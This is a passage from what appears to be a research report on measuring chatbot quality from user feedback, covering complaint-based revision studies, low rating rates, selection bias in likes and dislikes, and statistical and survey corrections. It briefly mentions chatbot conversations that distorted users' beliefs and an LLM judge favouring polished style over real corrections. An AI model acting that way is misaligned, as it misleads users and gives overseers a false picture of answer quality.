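| WildChat | Vicuna | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| WildChat | Mistral | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped in three of the four MT-Bench comparisons but hurt in all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely. Some of the noise could also come from errors in identifying complaints. On conversations people had fully labelled, only 61% of the messages GPT-4o-mini flagged were feedback, and it found 36% of all the feedback.

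Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that complaints are useful but that automatic scoring hides this. Besides the planted errors described earlier, they tested 1,000 complaints from real English conversations. They first had a model discard complaints that wouldn't apply to other users, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. The model kept about 48% of the complaints, and a person who checked 165 of its decisions agreed with 86% of them.

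A large and a small model then revised each answer, once with the complaint and once without. Another model checked whether the revision dealt with the complaint. An LLM judge separately chose the better revision.

| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Dealt with the complaint, revised without seeing it | 70% | 26% |
| Dealt with the complaint, revised after seeing it | 89% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the revision made without it | 55.4% | 51.8% |
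| Judge preferred the revision made with it | 32.5% | 35.0% |

The judge still chose the large model's revision with the complaint just 34% of the time in the 215 cases where only that revision had passed the check. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the judge was favouring polished style over a real correction. If so, the reward model and GPT-4 may have made the same mistake in the earlier study.

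The real conversations are weaker evidence for this than they seem. When people repeated the check on 63 revisions, their agreement with the model had a kappa of only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors. Kappa may be low partly because most revisions passed, but with a check this unreliable, it is hard to know whether the judge or the check was wrong in those 215 cases.

Random mistakes in the check would tend to make complaints look less helpful than they are. The bigger concern is a bias towards revisions by a model that has read the complaint. The check tests whether a revision dealt with the complaint, which a model can obviously do better after reading it, even if the user was wrong. If a user insists that a correct date is false, a revision that changes the date could pass. The planted errors avoid this problem because the complaint is known to be right, so they are better evidence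 that complaints can help.

The two studies also made slightly different comparisons. Liu and colleagues compared a revision with a fresh answer, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared two revisions of the same bad answer. Both findings could be right if a complaint helps a model repair an answer but writing a new one works about as well. Their results also differ because only Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed complaints that were matters of personal taste.

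*WILDREWARD* provides some evidence that doesn't depend on an LLM judge's preferences. On a test of choosing factually correct answers, its larger reward model scored 65.6%, compared with 64.4% for the best of eight conventional reward models. The larger model did worse than most of them on another standard test. Its training data also included positive reactions, so its performance can't be attributed to complaints alone.

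In another of their tests with planted errors, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had the simulated user say only that the answer was wrong, which is the closest equivalent to a bare click on dislike. This raised the repair rate by about 3 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one, compared with 9 and 32 when the user explained the correction. When the error was a swapped cause and effect, the large model did slightly worse after the bare complaint, though this could be chance.

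A team can run a similar test on its own disliked answers. It could have its model revise 200 of them twice, once with the user's reason and comment and once without, then ask people who know the subject which revisions are correct. These reviewers shouldn't know which revisions used the feedback, and they should judge the facts for themselves rather than check whether the model did what the user asked.

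## Which users rate, and which answers they rate

A dislike can lead to a fix only if someone clicks the button, and most users rarely do. Ratings from organic users depend on who uses the product, which of those users ever rate, and which answers prompt them to rate. A change in any of these can change the approval share even if the model stays the same.

Published response rates are mostly low, though they use different units.

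| Product | What users could do | How often they did it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's assistant (2025) | Add a heart | About 0.1% of messages |
| Google's internal coding assistant (2025) | Thumbs up or down | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations |
| Asta, a research assistant (2026) | Thumbs up or down | Fewer than 2% of reports |
| BlenderBot 3 (2022) | Like or dislike | About 4% to 5% of messages |
| compar:IA (2026) | Vote for a model | About 40 votes per 100 prompts |

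Outside comparison sites such as compar:IA, a team should expect to hear about a few answers in a hundred at best.

### Who uses the product

A chatbot's users change over time, and its ratings can change as a result. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) estimated from first names that about 80% of ChatGPT's weekly users were men in its first few months, and that slightly more than half were women by June 2025. Users with typically male names were more likely to ask for technical help, and such requests fell from 12% of messages to about 5% in the year to July 2025.

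People seem less satisfied with technical help than with most other answers. If they ask for less of it, ChatGPT's approval share could rise even if its answers don't improve.

Disappointed users may also leave. Nam and colleagues studied the messages that developers sent to Google's coding assistant over four weeks, and checked whether those developers used it in the next four. Those who didn't return had written more negative messages. The correlation was only 0.15, so other things mattered more, but departures like these would tend to make later ratings look better.

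The approval share can change between two periods because different people are rating. A team can check for this by comparing ratings from people who rated in both periods. If the share rises from 60% to 70% overall but stays at 60% among those people, a change in who is rating probably explains the rise.

### Which users ever rate

The 372 developers in the same study rated about 200 answers from about 120 conversations in nine weeks. Each conversation had one developer, so at most about 120 people, or a third of the sample, rated anything. The sample excluded people who had sent ten or fewer requests, who probably rate even less often.

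The ratings were also clustered. Some developers evidently rated several answers in a row, while most rated none. If they had rated answers at random, 200 ratings would have been spread over nearly 200 of the 6,300 conversations.

A team can check whether a few users dominate the ratings by counting ratings per user. Suppose 1,000 people rate one answer each and 70% of them click like, while ten enthusiasts rate 100 answers each and like only 20%. The approval share is 45% if each rating counts equally, but almost 70% if each person does. The team can see from the gap that the ten enthusiasts are pulling the share down, though neither figure covers people who never rate.

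The mix of raters can also shift over time. *Who's in Charge?* lists such a shift as one possible explanation for the rise in belief-distorting conversations in Claude's feedback data during 2025. Counting ratings from new and long-standing raters separately would help to distinguish a change in raters from a change in the conversations.

### Which answers prompt a rating

People are more likely to rate an answer that delights or infuriates them than an adequate one. ZenML's *Scaling User Feedback Analysis with LLM-Powered Classification and Clustering* (2026), a summary of a talk by an OpenAI employee, describes this pattern in ChatGPT's feedback. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) assume that the pattern holds for chatbots in general.

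Users probably leave many answers unrated partly because rating takes effort and brings them little. Sharma and colleagues cite workplace research that found people give detailed feedback only when they expect the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks. Someone who gets an email draft that is slightly too formal will probably just edit it.

Minor faults can go unrated for a long time. One of ChatGPT's personalities often brought up goblins and trolls. OpenAI traced the problem partly by having a language model read users' corrections and follow-up messages. According to ZenML, inferring feedback this way gave OpenAI two to three times as much feedback in total.

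To find out which answers get rated, the team needs the response rate for each topic, language and device. Here is a hypothetical example for a chatbot whose users rate 2% of answers.

| Language and device | Answers | Ratings | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, computer | 400,000 | 14,000 | 3.5% |
| English, phone | 300,000 | 3,000 | 1.0% |
| Arabic, computer | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2.0% |
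| Arabic, phone | 200,000 | 1,000 | 0.5% |

Arabic speakers on phones receive 20% of the answers but give 5% of the ratings. If the phone app displays Arabic text badly, the overall approval share will barely change. The team might also conclude that Arabic speakers dislike rating, when they rate less partly because they use phones more.

Longer conversations are also more likely to contain a rating. In Google's coding assistant, conversations with a negative tone averaged about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones. If developers rate 0.6% of turns regardless of quality, a ten-turn conversation has a 5.8% chance of containing a rating and a four-turn conversation has a 2.4% chance. A team that reads only rated conversations will see too many long, frustrating ones, even if frustration has no effect on how likely people are to rate a turn.

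### What ChatGPT users said in 2023

Response rates can show which users rate answers, but not why they do. Cooper and Zafiroglu asked 526 ChatGPT users about this in May 2023. They recruited through their own social media accounts, forums for AI enthusiasts, a ChatGPT Discord server and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. On Prolific, they first screened people for chatbot use and experience of giving feedback.

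The sample was unusual. Over three quarters were under 35, 41% had used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT, and 21% had worked in the field. Only 4.5% lived in North America and 1.8% in Asia. Cooper and Zafiroglu warn that their respondents don't statistically represent ChatGPT's users or even those who give feedback. The answers also depend on respondents' memories of what they clicked.

As reported earlier, 76% had used the thumbs and 29% had written a comment. Daily users were more likely to have used the thumbs, and people with earlier experience of AI tools were more likely to have written comments. Both associations were weak.

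Daily users may be more likely to have used the thumbs simply because they see more answers, even if they are no keener on rating. Someone who rates 2% of answers at random has an 18% chance of having rated at least one after ten answers, and an 87% chance after 100. Logs of ratings per answer could show whether daily users rate a larger share of answers, but Cooper and Zafiroglu had no access to any.

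They also asked the 152 people who had written comments why. Respondents could choose several motives and then had to name the main one, which received more weight.

| Motive | Weighted score |
|---|---|
| Contribute to AI development | 159 |
| Comment on a specific use | 94 |
| Report a technical problem | 74 |
| Suggest features or improvements | 73 |
| Express social or ethical concerns | 32 |
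| Other | 15 |

The scores are point totals, so they give only a range for the number of respondents. Between 11 and 32 of the 152 respondents must have chosen social or ethical concerns, depending on how many called them their main motive. That is a minority, but not a negligible one.

### Did the interface narrow what people reported?

Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that ChatGPT's feedback controls, by encouraging quick, individual judgements of single answers, helped lead users to see their role as improving the product's performance. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it asked for reports of risks and harms and ran a competition for them with prizes of $500 in credits. Over time, however, the opportunities to comment shrank from open-ended forms to buttons.

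The rival explanation is that people mostly care whether the chatbot works. The most common uses in the survey were answering specific questions and generating text, and a faulty spreadsheet formula raises no obvious ethical issue. The interface also had a checkbox for harmful answers, so users who noticed harm could report it without writing a long comment.

One survey result favours this rival explanation. The survey asked people who had written comments what kind of feedback was most useful for improving ChatGPT's "performance or impact". They could answer in their own words, away from ChatGPT's buttons, but they still mentioned technical problems and performance most often, and social and ethical concerns less often. Cooper and Zafiroglu could reply that people had already learned from the interface what counted as feedback, but the survey offers no way to test this.

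The list of motives is also imprecise, since a person who reported a racist answer might well have chosen "contribute to AI development". On this evidence, an interest in performance seems the simpler explanation for most of the pattern, though the interface could have strengthened the pattern.

An experiment could test whether the usual feedback interface misses real concerns about harm. After a dislike, a chatbot could ask half its users "What was wrong with this answer?" and the other half "Could this answer harm or mislead anyone?" If the second question produced many more reports of harm, and reviewers confirmed most of them, the usual interface was probably missing real concerns. If reviewers rejected most of the extra reports, the question probably led users to report harm that wasn't there.

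The argument about the interface is stronger for complaints that users couldn't make with the buttons at all, because the design alone is enough to establish that, without a survey of users' motives. Users couldn't change a submitted rating, so someone who gave legal advice a like and lost money on it a week later couldn't replace the like with a dislike. A group of teachers couldn't submit a joint complaint about how ChatGPT treats their subject.

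### Do raters lean negative?

Many developers assume that unhappy users rate more often than happy ones. In *Civil Society in the Loop*, Pustet, Steffen and colleagues (2025) expect the same from users of a tool that labels whether Telegram posts are conspiracy theories. They think users will correct a label they disagree with but have little reason to confirm one that is right. This is plausible, but they don't measure it, and checking labels is quite different from chatting.

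Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey provides a little evidence from ChatGPT users. Of 78 people who hadn't given feedback, 17 said they were satisfied and felt no need to, and only one was dissatisfied but thought feedback wouldn't help. The other 60 gave different reasons, most often that they didn't know about the option or lacked the time or interest.

The evidence from BlenderBot 3 is stronger. About half of users' ratings were dislikes, yet crowdworkers approved of most unrated messages. Crowdworkers may be easier to please than users, which would explain part of the gap, but it would be surprising if half of the unrated messages had annoyed users.

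Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, cite a far larger gap. They report that in one deployed system, quality was 34% according to user ratings, but the true figure was 83%. For both numbers to be right, users would have to be more than nine times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one. The example comes from an earlier filing about their own method, and they describe the 83% as "recovered", which suggests that the method produced that estimate. Their new paper tests the method on simulated ratings with a negative lean built in, so it can't show which way real users lean.

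In other products, most ratings are positive. Microsoft announced in February 2023 that 71% of ratings for Bing's new AI answers were thumbs-up, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft* (2023) reported. Those ratings came from the first week, when many users were probably excited to try something new. In October 2024, 75.7% of ratings for Claude were thumbs-up.

Most ratings can be likes even if dissatisfied users are more likely to rate than satisfied ones, because most answers may be good. The table shows, for different levels of true satisfaction, how likely dissatisfied users would have to be to rate, relative to satisfied ones, to produce Claude's 75.7% share of likes.

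| Answers that satisfied the user | Chance of rating when dissatisfied, compared with satisfied |
|---|---|
| 60% | About half |
| 76% | About the same |
| 90% | About 3 times |
| 95% | About 6 times |

Claude's approval share alone doesn't show whether users were more likely to rate satisfactory or unsatisfactory answers. If 95% of all its answers were satisfactory, users were much more likely to rate the unsatisfactory ones, despite the many likes. They were more likely to rate satisfactory answers if only 60% were satisfactory. The next section covers ways to estimate the share of all answers that were satisfactory.

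Chatterji and colleagues measured satisfaction automatically by having a language model look for satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the messages that ChatGPT users sent after an answer. Interactions classed as good were about three times as common as those classed as bad in late 2024, and more than four times as common by July 2025. The measure and users' thumbs ratings agreed on at least one comparison, with answers to requests for information or advice scoring higher on both than answers to requests to produce something, such as an email.

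That agreement supports the ranking, but not the ratio of four to one. Similar methods found mostly negative messages in Google's coding assistant, with seven for each positive one, and in a sample of WildChat, with about 17 for each positive one. OpenAI hasn't published the instructions it gave the model, so outsiders can't tell whether a neutral follow-up question could count as satisfaction. Some of the difference may also be real, since developers at work and people chatting at home want different things.

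The balance of good and bad interactions depends on what people use a chatbot for. In ChatGPT, conversations about feelings, greetings and games had more than seven good interactions for each bad one. The ratio was 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for images and other media. People often thank a chatbot for listening, but when a generated picture has a flaw, such as the wrong number of fingers, they have to complain to get a better one.

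The ratings a team receives also depend on which buttons it offers. Meta's hearts record only approval, and the thumbs-down in OpenAI's developer playground records only disapproval. A team therefore can't assume that a rule from another product, such as "unhappy users rate three times as often", applies to its own. It can instead ask a random sample of its users whether an answer was satisfactory and compare their replies with the ordinary ratings. People may ignore this question too, but far fewer will if it is short and appears only occasionally.

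### Why people may not rate private conversations

Users can lose some privacy by rating an answer. Depending on the provider, the company may store the conversation behind the rating for years, have staff read it, or train on it. If someone discusses their divorce with a chatbot for an hour, then asks for a lasagne recipe and clicks like on it, they may also share everything they wrote about the divorce.

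Users who know this have good reason not to rate sensitive conversations, which could leave those conversations heavily underrepresented in the data. If they contain 5% of all answers and users rate 0.5% of those answers, compared with 2% of others, they will supply only 1.3% of the ratings. The ratings they do receive may also lean negative, because an angry user might accept the loss of privacy while a satisfied one has little to gain by rating.

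There is good reason to expect that privacy concerns discourage some users from rating personal conversations, but little direct evidence of how large the effect is. Many users probably don't know what they share when they rate an answer. Some do rate very personal conversations, since the feedback data in *Who's in Charge?* included signs of vulnerability and emotional attachment to Claude. A low response rate for conversations about health wouldn't prove that privacy concerns were the cause, because a frightened person may have other things on their mind.

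A company could test whether privacy concerns keep users from rating by telling a random half of them, before they rate, that the conversation will be shared. If the share of conversations rated fell much more for health than for recipes, privacy would be the likely reason. The company would need to sort unrated conversations by topic, but its staff wouldn't have to read them. Chatterji and colleagues used software to remove personal details from about a million ChatGPT messages and a language model to classify them, so no researcher saw the text.

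Their sample still left out deleted conversations and users who had opted out of training. According to ZenML, OpenAI also infers feedback only from users who allow training. Implicit feedback therefore can't replace the missing ratings from people who avoid the buttons for privacy reasons, because many of them will be missing from it too.

A better solution is to let users rate a conversation without sharing it, as Anthropic does with its session ratings in Claude Code. The team can then ask for permission to read the conversation, and compare how often users refuse for each topic.

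## Estimating satisfaction from the ratings of a few

When dissatisfied users are more likely to rate than satisfied ones, the approval share understates how often a chatbot satisfies its users. The size of the error follows from three numbers. Suppose a share *q* of answers satisfies the user, satisfied users rate with probability *a*, dissatisfied users rate with probability *b*, and everyone who rates is sincere. Then

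approval share = *qa* ÷ (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*).

The approval share is the number of likes divided by the total number of ratings. Suppose 80% of answers satisfy users, and satisfied users rate 1% of the time while dissatisfied users rate 5% of the time. Then 1,000 answers produce 8 likes and 10 dislikes, so the approval share is 44%, even though 80% of the answers were satisfactory.

If a redesign makes the like button more inviting and doubles *a* to 2%, the same 1,000 answers receive 16 likes and 10 dislikes. The approval share rises to 62%, although the quality of the answers has not changed.

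### The missing ratio

The relationship is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the number of satisfied users for each dissatisfied one:

true odds = observed odds × (*b* ÷ *a*).

Before the redesign, the observed odds are 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8. Multiplying by the ratio of 5 gives true odds of 4, or 80% satisfied. Afterwards, the observed odds are 1.6 and the ratio is 2.5, so the true odds are still 4.

Nobody can work out *b* ÷ *a* from the ratings alone. All four chatbots in this table would get 8 likes and 10 dislikes per 1,000 answers.

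| Answers that satisfied the user | Chance of rating when satisfied | Chance of rating when dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 1.25% |
| 44% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 1% | 5% |
| 95% | 0.84% | 20% |

Another year of ratings would make the 44% estimate more precise, but the team still wouldn't know which row of the table applied. Without any assumption about who rates, the true share of satisfied users could be anywhere from 0.8% to 99%, because the 982 users who didn't rate might all have been unhappy or all happy.

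Statisticians call this problem self-censoring, which means that the outcome affects whether people report it. It is common in surveys about drug use, for example. *Causal Inference With Outcome-Dependent Missingness And Self-Censoring* (Chen, Malinsky and Bhattacharya, 2023) explains that researchers can't recover the full distribution of outcomes from self-censored data without adding assumptions.

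A team can at least state its assumption about who rates and report a range. If it believes that dissatisfied users are two to eight times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, an approval share of 44% means that 61% to 86% of answers were satisfactory.

A trend is still informative if the ratio stays the same. If the approval share rises from 44% to 50%, the observed odds rise by about a quarter, and so do the true odds. The true approval share would rise from 80% to 83% if the ratio is 5, or from 44% to 50% if it is 1. The team knows that the chatbot improved, but not by how much.

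### BlenderBot 3's 48% and 83%

BlenderBot 3's data allow a rough estimate of the ratio. Xu and colleagues counted 51,338 likes and 55,798 dislikes, which gives an approval share of 48%, the lowest of the chatbot's three. Crowdworkers judged 83.1% of its messages to be good. If the same share satisfied users, dissatisfied users must have been about 5.3 times as likely to rate as satisfied ones.

But users and crowdworkers disagreed even about the same messages. When each type of rating is weighted by how often users gave it, crowdworkers approved of about 68% of the rated messages, while users had liked only 48%. That disagreement accounts for 20 of the 35 points between the two headline figures. The other 15 points arise because crowdworkers approved of a smaller share of the rated messages than of all messages. By the crowdworkers' standard, users rated about 3.3% of good messages and 6.8%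 of bad ones, so they were only about twice as likely to rate a bad one.

Selection bias may explain more than 15 points of the gap. Crowdworkers mistake some bad messages for good ones and vice versa, which makes rated and unrated messages look more alike than they are. They approved of about 90% of liked messages and 49% of disliked ones. Suppose they approved of unrated messages at the same two rates, depending on whether the user was silently satisfied or dissatisfied. Since they approved of 82.5% of unrated messages, about 82% of those messages must have satisfied the user. Selection would then explain nearly the whole gap.

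That probably overestimates satisfaction. People are more likely to stay silent about mild annoyances, which an outsider is also more likely to overlook. If crowdworkers approved of 70% of the messages that silently annoyed users, only about 63% of unrated messages were satisfactory. The ratio *b* ÷ *a* is about 4.6 under the first assumption and 1.8 under the second. Dissatisfied users were probably more likely to rate messages, but the data are insufficient to show whether they were twice or five times as likely.

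These ratios also average over very different people. Only 31% of BlenderBot 3's users rated anything, and some of those who did were trying to mislead the chatbot, which violates the formula's assumption that ratings are sincere.

### Reweighting by topic

One common correction is to weight each topic by its share of the traffic instead of its share of the ratings. Here is a hypothetical chatbot with two topics.

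| Topic | Share of answers | Share of ratings | Approval share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| Writing | 70% | 40% | 80% |

The raw approval share is 56%, because most of the ratings are about coding. Weighting the topics by their share of answers raises it to 68%.

Reweighting by topic corrects for programmers rating more often than people who want help with a letter, but not for unhappy programmers rating more often than happy ones. If dissatisfied users are five times as likely to rate as satisfied users in both topics, the true figures are 77% for coding and 95% for writing, or 90% overall, and reweighting has closed only about a third of the gap between the raw average and the true one.

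Inverse-probability weighting counts each rating as one divided by the chance that the user would give it, so a rating with a 2% chance stands for 50 answers. If the chances are right, this gives the correct totals. In the first example, each like would count as 100 answers and each dislike as 20, so 8 likes and 10 dislikes would stand for 800 satisfactory answers and 200 unsatisfactory ones.

In practice, the team knows how often users rate answers in each topic, but not how often satisfied and dissatisfied users each do so. It therefore has to give likes and dislikes within a topic the same weight, which produces the same result as reweighting by topic.

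### Estimating the ratio with a hierarchical model

Morandi and Viswanathan also try to estimate the missing ratio. Their software sorts prompts into topics by meaning, and a hierarchical model then estimates each topic's share of satisfactory answers and its two response rates. The model pools information across topics, so a topic with five ratings gets an estimate close to the average for all topics, while one with 500 gets an estimate closer to its own data.

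Sharing information doesn't remove the basic problem. Each topic has three unknowns but only two counts, likes and dislikes, so many combinations of the unknowns fit the counts equally well, as with the four chatbots in the first table.

The model therefore needs a prior, a range of values that its designers consider plausible before they see the ratings. The best-performing version, the "informed" model, assumes that satisfied users rate about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to rate. Both priors are loose; the second gives roughly a two-thirds chance that the ratio is between 1.4 and 4.6. Morandi and Viswanathan put only a weak prior on the share of satisfactory answers, since a strong one would supply the result they wanted to estimate.

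Testing the model required data in which true satisfaction was known. The test used 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four answers to each prompt and a GPT-4 score for each answer. An answer counted as satisfactory if it scored at least 7 out of 10, which 62.5% did. Simulated users then rated some of the answers. Satisfied users rated between 2% and 12% of the time, depending on the topic, and dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to rate.

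| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 62.5% | – |
| Raw ratings | 26.2% | – |
| Inverse-probability weighting by topic | 37.9% | – |
| Hierarchical, with happy and unhappy users equally likely to rate | 36.4% | 33.1% to 39.5% |
| Hierarchical, with the same two response rates in every topic | 84.7% | 83.2% to 86.0% |
| Hierarchical, with separate rates and weak priors | 30.0% | 14.0% to 52.7% |
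| Hierarchical, with separate rates and informed priors | 54.8% | 37.6% to 72.0% |

The informed model came closest and was the only hierarchical model in the table whose interval contained the true value. Narrow intervals can be misleading. The first hierarchical model was 26 points off with an interval only six points wide, because it treated a false assumption as certain. The second could estimate its 20 unknowns from 36 counts only because it wrongly assumed that response rates were the same in all 18 topics.

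A team couldn't have spotted the mistake by checking how well each model predicted the ratings, because the first hierarchical model did almost as well as the informed one. A model can very accurately describe the users who leave ratings and still be badly wrong about those who don't.

### How far the simulation supports the method

The simulation is useful evidence that the informed model can work when its assumptions are roughly right. It is much weaker evidence about real chatbots, partly because the simulated users rated 16.7% of answers, several times the rate in most products, and never clicked the wrong button or disliked an answer for a strange reason.

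Using GPT-4's scores as the truth is a reasonable way to check whether the calculation can recover a hidden number, but it doesn't test whether the result would match what people think of the answers. Morandi and Viswanathan acknowledge this and leave a test on a labelled real deployment for later.

They also dropped about 49% of the answers because the software couldn't assign their prompts to a topic. In a real product, such prompts could include many of the unusual requests that a chatbot handles worst, and an estimate that leaves them out covers only the half of the traffic that is easy to sort.

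The priors suited the simulation. Satisfied users' response rates ranged from 2% to 12% and averaged 7%, the centre of the prior. For dissatisfied users, the typical ratio was about 3.2, close to the prior's 2.5. The match was partly deliberate, since Morandi and Viswanathan say they calibrated the 7% to the simulator. They advise other teams to choose new values, which is essential for a product whose users rate only 1% of answers.

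Their suggested way of choosing those values is flawed because the centre of the resulting prior only restates the assumption that about half of all answers are satisfactory. Under that assumption, they take dislikes divided by likes as the ratio *b* ÷ *a*. With 8 likes and 10 dislikes, the ratio is 1.25. Multiplying the observed odds of 0.8 by 1.25 gives true odds of 1, or 50% satisfied. Any other counts give the same result because the likes and dislikes cancel out.

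Morandi and Viswanathan reply that the priors are loose enough to allow a true share anywhere between 30% and 70%, which they consider a generous range for a commercial product. But the deployed system they cite has 34% approval and a supposed true quality of 83%, which is outside that range. For that system, the shortcut gives a ratio of 1.9, while the true ratio would have to be above nine.

The informed model can also make an estimate worse. Morandi and Viswanathan repeated the test with different limits on how much more likely dissatisfied users were to rate. These are the errors in percentage points.

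| Highest possible ratio | Raw ratings | Weighting by topic | Informed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to rate, the informed model was off by 12.5 points and the raw ratings by only 2.5. The paper's abstract gives the raw error as 25 to 43 points across the whole range, which doesn't match the paper's table. The model performed very well at the other end of the range, where the raw ratings were off by 43 points.

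Whether to use it therefore depends on how strongly a product's raters lean negative, which is the very thing the team doesn't know.

In a further test, Morandi and Viswanathan simulated the users 50 times, always with the same limit of ten, and the model's interval contained the true value every time. This is good evidence that the model's intervals aren't too narrow under those conditions. But the intervals were typically 40 points wide, and one that runs from most users being unhappy to nearly three quarters being happy won't help a team decide much. More ratings of the same kind would probably do little to narrow it, since they wouldn't supply the missing ratio.

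### Asking a random sample

The best solution is to collect data from people who wouldn't normally rate. In *HaTS*, a 2014 account of Google's satisfaction surveys, Müller and Sedley warn that feedback forms open to everyone attract people who are having a problem. Google instead chose users at random each week and invited them to take a short survey inside the product.

The survey sampled users rather than page views, so frequent visitors weren't much more likely than others to get an invitation. After an invitation, a user didn't get another for 12 weeks, so at most about 8% of users were invited in any week. The invitation was easy to see but didn't block the page, and its neutral wording, "Help us improve", was meant to attract more than the people who wanted to complain or praise. The survey asked how "satisfied or dissatisfied" people were.

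A chatbot team could choose answers at random and ask "Did this answer meet your needs?" below each one. The software should make the choice before anyone knows how the conversation will go. If the question appears only when a user closes a conversation or reaches the tenth message, the sample is no longer random.

The team also has to decide whether to measure the average satisfaction rate across users or the share of all answers that were satisfactory. Suppose 90 people each get one answer and 90% of those answers are satisfactory, while ten people each get 100 answers and 70% of those are satisfactory. Asking each person to rate one answer gives 88% on average, but only 72% of all answers were satisfactory. To estimate the second figure, the team should weight each person's rating by the number of answers that person received.

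Müller and Sedley usually aimed for 400 or 1,000 replies, which give margins of error of about 5 and 3 percentage points. These margins account only for random sampling error, not for people who saw the question and ignored it, so the team should record how many people it asked as well as how many replied. Claude Code occasionally asks users about a session. According to Anthropic's *Data policies*, the company records when a user picks "Dismiss", and a setting controls how likely the question is to appear.

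The formula for the approval share still applies to a random sample, but the two response rates should be much closer together. Suppose a team asks about 1,000 answers, 80% of which were satisfactory, and gets replies from 30% of satisfied users and 40% of dissatisfied ones. It receives 240 positive replies and 80 negative ones, or 75% positive. That is five points too low, compared with 36 points in the first example. Even if the team assumes nothing about the people who didn't reply, the true share must be between 24% and 92%, a narrower range than 0.8% to 99%.

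The survey can also supply the missing ratio for ordinary ratings. If 80% of 400 replies are positive and the approval share is 44%, then *b* ÷ *a* is about 5, with a margin of error from roughly 4 to 6.5. The team can use this ratio to correct its ratings for the next few weeks, then run the survey again, but it should also remeasure the ratio whenever the buttons change. After the redesign in the first example, using the old ratio of 5 with an approval share of 62% would give an estimate of 89% satisfied, when the true figure was still 80%.

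### Following up people who don't reply

A second request to people who ignored the first can show whether they differ from those who replied. Li, Ying and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data*, using a postal survey about the 2020 US presidential election, for which official turnout figures exist.

Of the 3,892 people in the analysis, 1,312 replied to the first questionnaire, 495 replied to a later one and 2,085 never replied. Turnout was 87.9% among the first group and 81.9% among the second. Turnout among those who never replied must have been only about 42% for the overall figure to match the official turnout.

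| Method | Estimated turnout |
|---|---|
| Official figure for eligible voters | 66.4% |
| Everyone who replied | 86.2% |
| Assuming non-responders resemble the late responders | 84.2% |
| Weighting by age, education and other traits | 80.6% |
| Model using the follow-up | 66.5% |

Weighting by people's traits removed less than a third of the error, much as reweighting by topic does for ratings. The follow-up model's estimate was very close to the true figure, although its interval ran from 54.8% to 78.1%. Some people may also have falsely said they voted, in which case the model's accuracy was partly luck.

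The follow-up helps because it adds two counts but only one unknown. The model assumes that voting changes people's odds of replying by the same factor both times. The team then has four counts and four unknowns, so it can solve for all the unknowns. Here is how this could work for a chatbot that asks 1,000 people about an answer.

| | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
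| Replied to the first question | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| Replied to the second question | 60 | 25 | 71% |
| Never replied | 540 | 75 | 88% |

The team sees the first two rows and knows that 615 people never replied. The share satisfied rises slightly from the first question to the second, which suggests that happier people are slower to reply. If dissatisfaction triples the odds of replying each time, all four counts fit a total of 800 satisfied people out of 1,000, and no other total fits them.

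This calculation is very sensitive to chance. If 30 replies to the second question were dissatisfied instead of 25, the estimate would fall from 80% to 67%. A team would need many thousands of people to get a reliable result.

The assumption could also fail if people's opinions change before the second question. Someone who liked a chatbot's tax advice on Monday might discover by Friday that it was wrong. Asking again the next day would reduce this problem, but too many reminders would annoy people.

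A team can also check for selection by randomly varying how hard it tries to get replies. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) describes an email survey in which researchers randomly assigned people different incentives and up to two reminders. The response rate was 1.9% with neither and about 4.5% with the most encouragement. A chatbot team could send reminders to a random half of its sample. If the reminders bring in many more replies but the share satisfied stays the same, selection is probably modest. If the share changes, people who reply easily clearly differ from those who need a reminder, and the team shouldn't treat either group's average as the average for all users.

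### Judging unrated answers

Some people will never reply, so the team should also have reviewers judge a random sample of unrated answers. If they judge 400 and find 80% good, the margin of error is about four percentage points. The reviewers should also judge some liked and disliked answers, without knowing which are which. In the BlenderBot 3 data, for instance, readers could easily mistake the whole gap between 48% and 83% for selection bias if crowdworkers hadn't judged rated messages too.

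Reviewers can find errors that users miss, but they can't always tell whether an answer was what the user wanted. It is therefore worth choosing some of the reviewed answers from the random survey, so that the team can compare reviewers' judgements with those of users who don't normally rate. If reviewers approve of most answers that surveyed users found unsatisfactory, the team should trust the survey on satisfaction and use reviewers mainly to check facts and harms.

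LLM judges would be much cheaper, but a team should test them on its own users first. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four LLM judges could predict which parts of personalised research reports users would like. The judges had the same background material as the users, along with six examples, yet did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. If a team used such judges to fill in the missing ratings for a million answers, its estimate could be precise but almost useless for judging whether users were satisfied.

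## Paid testers, volunteers and their incentives

A team that recruits testers can get a rating for nearly every answer the testers see, so it doesn't have to guess what users who leave no rating think. But these ratings come from people who might never have used the chatbot without being asked. Whether ordinary users would agree with the ratings depends on who the testers are, what they ask the chatbot and what they gain by rating.

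### How testers differ from users

Testers usually don't need the answers to their questions. Someone who has to file a tax return will eventually find out if the chatbot gave the wrong deadline. A tester who asks about the deadline just to fill a category may never check, and will probably judge the answer by how convincing it sounds. Because testers know they are testing, some will look for faults that a busy user would ignore. One advantage of testers is that they can ask questions they already know the answers to.

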